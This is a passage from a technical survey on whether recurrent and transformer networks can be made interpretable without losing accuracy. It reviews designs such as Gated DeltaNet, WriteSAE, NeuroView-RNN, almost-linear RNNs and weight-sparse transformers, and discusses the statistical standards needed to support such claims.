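In some newer designs the memory is a matrix, and individual entries are an even less natural choice of unit. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, whose memory $S$ changes at each word according to

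$$S_t = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The key $k_t$ determines where the network writes, and the value $v_t$ determines what it writes. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the memory it keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly it writes. At later words, the network reads the memory with a query vector. Suppose the network stores the value (3, 5) with the key (1, 0), then writes (2, 2) with the same key. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, the new value replaces the old one, and a query of (1, 0) returns (2, 2). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) explains that Mamba-2 adds new associations to a decayed memory without first subtracting the old value. With no decay, the same query in Mamba-2 would return (5, 7).

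A key of (0.6, 0.8) would have written to both rows of the matrix. Rotating all the keys and queries together would change the matrix entries without changing what a query returns. It is therefore more natural to interpret a whole write than a single entry.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders to describe the memory as a combination of learned writes, called atoms. To test an atom, Young replaced the model's own write with the atom at a word where it was active, then measured how far the model's final predictions moved. In a Gated DeltaNet model with 0.8 billion parameters, replacing the write changed the predictions less than deleting it did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. In Mamba-2 the figure was 88.1 per cent.

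An atom can do better than deletion and still have a large error, though. In the first of the three layers tested, the atom had a smaller error than deletion at 93.9 per cent of positions, but its median error was still 73 per cent of the error from deletion. In the middle layer it was 37 per cent. The method failed in some models, performing close to chance in RWKV-7 and in a Gated DeltaNet model with 4 billion parameters, where atoms did better than deletion only 48 per cent of the time, even though the autoencoder reconstructed that model's memory more accurately.

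When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point, fewer than 1 per cent of the atoms had a close match, although the numbers of the two main types of atom stayed similar. An atom's label therefore depends partly on the training run.

Young could also control the text by editing the memory. Writing a chosen direction into it at three successive words, at three times the usual strength, made target words appear in every continuation, compared with 33.3 per cent before. The model had ranked these words between 100th and 1,000th. The same kind of edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

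### Networks with readable units

Even if some networks spread information across many units, others may have readable units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the choice of a unit, a direction or a circuit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective unit should then check whether the rest of the population can do the same job, and those who find a pattern across the population should check whether a few units are enough to produce it.

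The roles assigned to some units have held up in demanding tests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre, Viscione and colleagues studied networks that switch at random between clusters of states. Units that accumulate noise drive a group of "kick neurons", which push the state from one cluster to another. Suppressing the kick neurons, or their input from the noise-accumulating units, stopped the switching. Strengthening the kick pushed the state past its destination, while the same changes to control units left the switching intact. Interventions also support the roles assigned to the number units in LSTMs and the path channels in the Sokoban network.

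Designers can also encourage readable units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) adds units to a transformer that carry a value from word to word, each with its own learned rate of forgetting. The units initially kept their values indefinitely, but after training their median half-life was about 1.5 words, which means keeping roughly 63 per cent of the value at each step. In the later layers, some of these units respond to words that call for a particular word soon afterwards. One kind activates at a comparative such as "larger" and helps to predict "than", and another does the same for passive verbs and "by". These readable units make up only a few per cent of the network.

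## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Probing a trained network, plotting its weights or clustering its states does not change its predictions, so these methods cannot reduce its accuracy. The risk is that the explanation does not match the network. Suppose a network answers 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an automaton extracted from it also scores 90 per cent. If they never get the same question wrong, they agree on only 80 per cent of the questions. The automaton is then a poor account of the network, even though it is just as accurate. An explanation should therefore come with a figure for how often it agrees with the network, including on questions the network gets wrong.

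Constraining a network during training to make it readable changes what it learns. Accuracy may fall, or it may rise if the constraint suits the task. Nguyen claims that a balance penalty left performance unchanged but gives no accuracy figures. Studies of other constraints do report them.

### A small set of states

Wang and colleagues, who build each hidden state from a few learned centroids, tested their networks on film reviews from IMDB and on images of handwritten digits that the network reads one pixel at a time. These are the percentages of errors, with 10 centroids for the reviews and 100 for the digits:

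| Network | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| LSTM, mixture of centroids | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| LSTM with peepholes, mixture of centroids | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| LSTM with peepholes, most probable centroid only | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| LSTM with peepholes, centroid drawn approximately at random | 11.0 | 6.7 |

The mixture did better than the matching baseline on both tasks, which supports the paper's claim that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. But the versions in the last two rows, which use roughly one centroid at each step and are the easiest to read as automata, did worse than the baseline on both tasks.

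The constraint also does not restrict an LSTM's cell state. Wang and colleagues applied it to plain recurrent networks and GRUs, which have no separate cell state, and got errors on the digits of 31.9 and 13.6 per cent respectively. Neither network had converged after the usual number of training rounds.

The constraint helped most on formal languages. On palindromes of up to 100 letters, the ordinary LSTM made 31.2 per cent errors. Adding peepholes alone reduced this to 28.4 per cent and adding centroids alone to 28.0 per cent, but adding both reduced it to 10.5 per cent. For nested parentheses, the training strings were at most five levels deep. On strings 10 to 20 levels deep, the error fell from 33.4 per cent for the ordinary LSTM to 0.1 per cent with peepholes and centroids. That comparison doesn't include an LSTM with peepholes alone, so some of the improvement may come from the peepholes.

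A tighter limit could even improve accuracy. With a smaller training set, the error rate on strings of this depth was 9.6 per cent with a limit of two centroids and 18.9 per cent with a limit of five. The network mostly used two centroids on this task anyway.

### One output layer for all time steps

An ordinary recurrent classifier bases its decision on the last hidden state, which makes it hard to tell when the network found its evidence. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, instead connect every hidden state directly to the output:

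$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^{(t)}\big)^\top \max(h_t, 0)$$

Here $V^{(t)}$ is a separate matrix of output weights for step $t$, and $f(x)$ holds one score per class. Each step makes an exact contribution to each score. If three steps contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 1.2, the score is 1.5 and most of it comes from the third step. The design is called NV-RNN, NV-GRU or NV-LSTM, depending on the recurrent layer.

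Barberan and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks, and with networks that average their hidden states, on 20 time-series datasets. They tried 32, 64 and 128 units and reported the best accuracy. The table gives the highest percentage that any plain network, GRU or LSTM reached in each form on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Last state | Averaged states | All states (NV) |
|---|---|---|---|
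| Wine | 63.0 | 79.6 | 100 |
| Adiac | 49.6 | 31.5 | 74.7 |
| Chlorine Concentration | 60.1 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| Rock | 74.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Chinatown | 97.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Ham | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 |

Over all 20 datasets, the best NV network beat the best alternative on 14, tied on three and lost on three.

The NV design adds capacity, so these gains do not show that making a network readable leaves its accuracy intact. In the Rock dataset, each series has 2,844 steps and belongs to one of four classes. With 128 units, an ordinary output layer has 512 weights, while the NV layer has 1,456,128. The NV network also does not have to carry early evidence through thousands of steps. This probably explains much of the improvement, since the advantage tended to be larger on longer series.

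On film reviews, the NV-GRU was less accurate than the GRU with all three kinds of word vector, scoring 90.12, 89.56 and 87.76 per cent against 91.87, 91.46 and 89.98. Barberan and colleagues describe this as "on par" and attribute the drop to the zeros that pad short reviews to 1,000 words. Another likely reason is that each output weight is tied to a word position, and a given position has no fixed role across reviews. On videos of human actions, the NV networks were 2.2 to 7.1 points more accurate than the ordinary networks, but they were trained with a learning rate ten times as high, and their output layer also received features directly from the image-processing layers.

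A large weight at step 40 shows that the classifier uses the hidden state there, but the input at that step may not have mattered, because the hidden state also carries information from earlier steps. Barberan and colleagues tested the weights on the Chinatown data, which has 24 steps and two classes, by setting the inputs at the highest-weighted steps to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.4 per cent to 72.7 with one step zeroed and 43.9 with five, then rose to 89.5 with ten. They suggest that zeroing ten steps also removed some that counted against the correct class. With two classes, an accuracy below 50 per cent suggests that the zeros misled the classifier as well as removing information.

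### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The networks in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) are readable mainly because they are small. A convolutional network turns each camera image into 32 features, and 19 recurrent neurons turn these into a steering command through 253 connections. Connecting every feature and every neuron to every neuron would take 969 connections, so the network has about a quarter of the possible ones. A drawing of it can show every connection without a cutoff, so a missing line means that there is no connection.

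A study of this network could have found that interpretability lowered performance or improved it, depending on which test it reported. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020), a news report, describes the network's squared error as comparable with that of larger networks, including an LSTM. Lechner and colleagues state that the LSTM did best in the passive test, which measures predictions without letting the network drive, but failed to drive properly when they introduced disturbances.

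It is hard to attribute either result to the sparse wiring. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the individual cells also follow different mathematical principles from earlier models, so the comparison with an LSTM changes several things at once. Lechner and colleagues also skipped an exhaustive search of the training settings because it would have required too much computation, and they expect that a systematic search would improve performance.

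### Networks that are almost linear

Linear networks are easy to analyse but cannot solve some tasks. Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, therefore made the amount of nonlinearity adjustable (a journal published the paper in 2026). Their network follows

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + b$$

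where $z_t$ is the state of $M$ units and $s_t$ is the input. The function $\Phi$ leaves most units unchanged and sets negative values to zero in only $P$ of them. Each of these $P$ units is either on or off, which divides the possible states into $2^P$ regions. Within a region the network is exactly linear, so a researcher can calculate its fixed points and how quickly it forgets.

Adding one nonlinear unit to a linear network is enough to solve the addition task. The network reads a series of random numbers, two of which are marked, and has to output the sum of those two. A linear network cannot do this because it gives the number at each step a fixed weight, whether or not the number is marked. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the nonlinear unit receives the number plus the mark minus 1, where the mark is 1 for a marked number and 0 otherwise. A marked 0.7 gives 0.7, while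 an unmarked 0.7 gives −0.3, which the unit turns into zero. A linear unit then adds up these values to get the right answer. The trained networks learned a different solution, in which the state drifts steadily and jumps at each marked number.

The table compares 50-unit networks that differ in their number of nonlinear units. It also includes an LSTM and a GRU for comparison. In the copying task, the networks had to repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. In the context task, an initial cue determined whether they had to reverse their decision.

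| Task | None | 3 of 50 | All 50 | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, % of symbols correct | 58 | 92 | 39 | 54 | 69 |
| Addition, mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Context, % correct | 50 | 95 | 95 | – | – |

The differences were small on less artificial data. Almost-linear networks correctly classified 98.2 per cent of digits presented pixel by pixel, compared with 98.5 per cent for LSTMs and 98.0 per cent for GRUs. On spoken commands, all three networks scored between 99.0 and 99.1 per cent.

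The advantage of partly linear networks seems to come from training rather than from what they can represent. Units in fully nonlinear networks were often so far from zero that they behaved linearly, which suggests that these networks could have used the simpler solution. Their errors were erratic during training on the copying task. On the addition task, the best single network was fully nonlinear, although such networks were less reliable. When Brenner and Koppe trained networks on 11 tasks at once, those with one to eight nonlinear units were clearly better with 20 examples per task, but fully nonlinear ones were best with 500.

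Part of the computation happens outside the readable recurrent layer. For reviews, digits and speech, nonlinear layers process the input before it reaches the recurrent units. The analysis of the reviews found one direction along which evidence accumulates, much like a line attractor, but it does not explain how the earlier layers turn the word "terrible" into evidence.

### Measuring the trade-off in transformers

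In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured both readability and performance. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They measured capability by the model's loss when predicting code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at or below 0.15 while every other node was held at its mean, then counted the connections among the nodes in that set. They considered a model with fewer of these connections more interpretable.

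At equal capability, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size shrank the circuits but made its predictions worse. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. A developer can therefore make a model more readable without losing accuracy by using a larger model and more computing. However, Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

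The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, and that their share is far larger than in dense models.

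Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activities. The dense model's predictions stay the same, so it loses no accuracy, but researchers then have to show that the sparse model works in the same way as the dense one.

### What "no loss of accuracy" requires

Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. On film reviews, Brenner and Koppe compared completely linear networks with ones that had 100 nonlinear units and found no significant difference ($t = -1.34$, $p = 0.20$). With about ten networks of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for a result like this runs from somewhat past zero in the opposite direction to about 2.6 times the observed difference. The result is therefore reassuring only if the observed difference was small.

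Researchers should therefore decide before the experiment how much loss they would accept, such as 1 percentage point, and then check whether the whole interval lies within that margin. In the digit results, the almost-linear networks were between 0.1 and 0.5 points worse than the LSTMs, if the reported spreads of 0.2 points are standard deviations over ten networks. They would pass with a margin of 1 point and fail with a margin of 0.2, so choosing the margin afterwards could decide the outcome. Barberan and colleagues set no margin, which let them describe a loss of about 2 points as "on par".

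Small test sets cannot support any reasonable margin. A network that gets 18 of 20 cases right, in a test as small as Nguyen's, has a measured accuracy of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. To estimate the difference between two networks to within a margin $m$, when both have accuracy $p$ and each has its own test set, the number of cases needed for each is

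$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.01$, this is about 6,900 cases for each network. At that size, the interval extends 1 point either side of the observed difference, so a readable network that is exactly as accurate as its baseline will appear slightly worse, and fail the test, about half the time. It needs about 14,100 cases for each network to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

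Testing both networks on the same cases usually requires far fewer cases. The share $d$ of cases that exactly one network gets right then replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. If $d$ is 4 per cent, about 1,540 cases are enough for an interval of 1 point either side.

By this standard, the 25,000 IMDB test reviews are more than enough, since they give a margin of error of about half a point at 90 per cent accuracy. Many of the time-series datasets are far too small. The accuracies on OliveOil move in steps of 3.33 points, as they would with 30 test cases, so a single case makes more difference than a 1-point gap in accuracy.

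Testing on more cases does not reduce the variation between training runs. In the copying task, the accuracy of Brenner and Koppe's LSTMs had a spread of 12 points, so two runs of the same design could easily differ by more than most of the effects in this section. Wang and colleagues and Barberan and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so the variation between their runs is unknown.

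Both designs also need equal tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned their ordinary networks for the best performance, which makes their comparison stricter. Reporting the best of several settings inflates any design's score, especially on small test sets. With 50 cases and a true accuracy of 75 per cent, picking the best of three equally good networks adds about 5 points on average if their errors are independent. Most of this cancels out if both designs get three attempts, but a researcher who tries 20 versions of the new design and one of the old will find an improvement that does not exist. Choosing the settings on separate validation data avoids the problem.

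### Measuring the gain in interpretability

A claim that a network became more readable without losing accuracy also requires a measure of readability. Barberan and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to be understood by a person, but they did not test whether people understood their networks better. Ramin Hasani says in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that it is possible to identify the role of every cell in any of the steering network's driving decisions. The paper's plots of each neuron's output during driving can suggest such roles, but on their own they show only correlation.

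The easiest measures count something, such as the connections in a circuit or the regions that an almost-linear network visits. Among Brenner and Koppe's copying networks, the best one with three nonlinear units stayed mostly in a few regions, while the best fully nonlinear one used hundreds. Counts let researchers compare many networks, but Gao and colleagues warn that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. The Sokoban network described earlier has thousands of units that are easy to summarise because they do the same job on different squares. A circuit of nine connections, however, would explain little if nobody could say what its nodes represent.

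Researchers can check an explanation against the right answer when that answer is known, as Wang and colleagues did with the automata they extracted for formal languages. No such check was possible for film reviews, because they have no correct automaton.

A more general test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. Two open brackets among ten symbols give 0.2, so the model correctly classifies the list as nested. Two among 20 give 0.1, so it wrongly classifies the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted that longer lists would cause such errors, and they did. Dense models of similar capability made the same errors. The follow-up to Lakretz and colleagues'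 work used the unit map of an ordinary LSTM to predict errors, so an explanation can pass this kind of test even if the network was not designed to be readable.

None of the experiments described here asked people to use the explanations. In a direct comparison, one group would get a map of the constrained network and another would get a map of the ordinary one, made with the same effort. Each group would predict what its network does on new inputs, or which answers change when a particular unit is switched off. The inputs need to be balanced, because if switching off a unit changes nothing in 90 per cent of cases, someone could be right that often by always predicting "no change", without looking at the map.

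This test needs a large sample too. If one group gets 70 of 100 predictions right and the other gets 60, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 13, so the maps might be equally useful. With 400 predictions per group, the margin would be under 7 points, though somewhat larger in practice because predictions by the same person are not independent.
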